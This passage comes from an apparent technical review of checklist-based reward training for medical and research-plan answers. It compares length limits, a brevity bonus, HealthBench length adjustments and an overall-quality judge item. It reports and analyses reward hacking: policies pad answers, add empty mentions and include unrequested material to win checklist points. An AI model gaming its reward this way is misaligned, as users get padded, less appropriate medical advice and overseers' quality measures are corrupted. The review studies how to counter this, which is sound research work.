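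It scores 0.7, the same as the long response, and also omits the booster. A length limit can't distinguish between two responses of equal length. If the last sentence were "Get a booster today", the response would score a perfect 1.0 even with the urgent advice at the end of a list.

When length is limited, a policy gains most from the criteria it can meet in the fewest words. In medicine, that favours empty mentions, which raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100 in the edit test. If a mention takes 50 characters, a length penalty would have to deduct 73 points for every 500 characters to cancel its reward, and it would penalise useful advice at the same rate.

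A length limit should work better where merely mentioning an item earns no credit. On science checklists, naming an item usually left the reward unchanged, and the guidelines for research plans were meant to withhold credit for empty claims. This may partly explain why the word limit looks more successful for research plans than the lower limit does in medicine, though the two experiments also used different models, judges and measures of quality.

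### Rewarding brevity without starving the answer

A fixed limit has to suit every prompt, and a question about a complex drug regimen needs more room than one about a cut hand. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a 32-billion-parameter medical model, describes a more flexible method. Its developers found that checklist training made answers "cover everything", so they added a bonus for brevity:

bonus = 4 / √(response length)

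A response gets the bonus only if its checklist score is outside the lowest fifth of its group and the group's 20th-percentile score has passed a set threshold. The policy therefore can't earn the bonus with a short answer that meets few criteria.

The bonus is weakest for very long answers, where padding is worst. If length is in tokens, cutting an answer from 3,000 to 1,500 adds only 0.03 to the reward, about the value of one criterion on a 30-item checklist, while cutting one from 600 to 300 adds 0.07. The condition for the bonus also equates a high checklist score with quality, so a padded answer can qualify while a focused one does not. On a sample of HealthBench conversations, the developers shortened the model's answers while its score kept rising. That score mostly measures coverage, so it can't show whether the answers became more appropriate.

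The effect of a length penalty also depends on which text it applies to. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), penalising long reasoning cut the model's score on CL-bench, a test of learning from supplied material, from 24.6 to 20.9, below the 22.8 it had scored before reinforcement learning. This supports Goel and colleagues' decision to limit only the final plan. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) penalises reasoning length because its checklist is applied to the reasoning itself, which gives the policy an incentive to pad it. A length penalty is easiest to justify for the text that earns the checklist points.

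### How health benchmarks charge for length

Evaluators face the same problem as trainers, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a benchmark's criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts scores on HealthBench and on HealthBench Professional, its benchmark for clinicians' use:

adjusted score = raw score − k × (L − 2,000) / 500

Here L is the mean response length in characters, and scores run from 0 to 100. Answers of 2,000 characters keep their score, longer ones lose points and shorter ones gain them. OpenAI set the rate k for each benchmark by running several of its models at different verbosity settings:

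| Benchmark | Points per 500 characters (k) |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 |

The adjustment can move a model from first place to last. Of the five models in the system card, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw HealthBench score, 64.2, with answers averaging 4,222 characters. After adjustment it had the lowest, 50.9. The formula can also raise the score of a model that writes short answers. According to LLMReference's *HealthBench* page, a GPT-5.6 model averaging 1,764 characters rose from 55.6 to 57.0. Vellum also gives a length-adjusted HealthBench Professional score of 63.4% for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

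The low rate for HealthBench Consensus matters because that benchmark uses the physicians' criteria behind the appropriateness scores. Greater verbosity barely changed OpenAI's results on it. GPT-5.1 scored 95.8 before adjustment with answers averaging 4,171 characters, while GPT-5.4 scored 96.4 with 2,238. Scores this close to 100 leave little room for differences, but they show that a capable model can write long answers that still meet the physicians' criteria.

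A length adjustment designed to compare finished models would do little to deter padding in training. At HealthBench's rate, a 50-character mention would lose 0.3 points, far less than the 7.3 it gains in the edit test. Adding correct but unrequested material gained 22.7 points, so it would still raise the score unless it ran to about 3,800 characters. HealthBench's rate comes from different models and checklists, so these comparisons are only a rough guide.

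### Using a limit and an item together

A length limit may be enough when a developer knows how long a good answer should be and the criteria take real effort to meet. It can also curb repetition, as in the cough answer that repeatedly ended and restarted. Some checklists may not need a limit, as the shorter answers in *Health-SCORE* suggest.

An overall-quality item improves on a length limit when a few words are enough to make a response worse. In the edit test, the item reduced the reward for empty mentions and made needless tests lower the score. A length limit would allow both. But the item's weight is too small to offset a large amount of unrequested material, which a limit leaves less room for.

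A length limit could also keep the overall-quality item useful for longer. The item stops affecting training when the judge fails every response in a group, which is more likely once a policy writes very long answers. If a limit kept answers near their original length, the judge could continue to pass some responses and fail others.

None of these experiments combines a length limit with an overall-quality item. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports separate runs with the halved limit and with the item. Goel and colleagues came closest by pairing a strict limit with general guidelines, but their judge applied the guidelines to each criterion separately instead of judging the whole plan. A direct test would train medical policies under a limit near 3,000 characters, with and without the item, and evaluate them on the physicians' criteria and in rubric-free comparisons.
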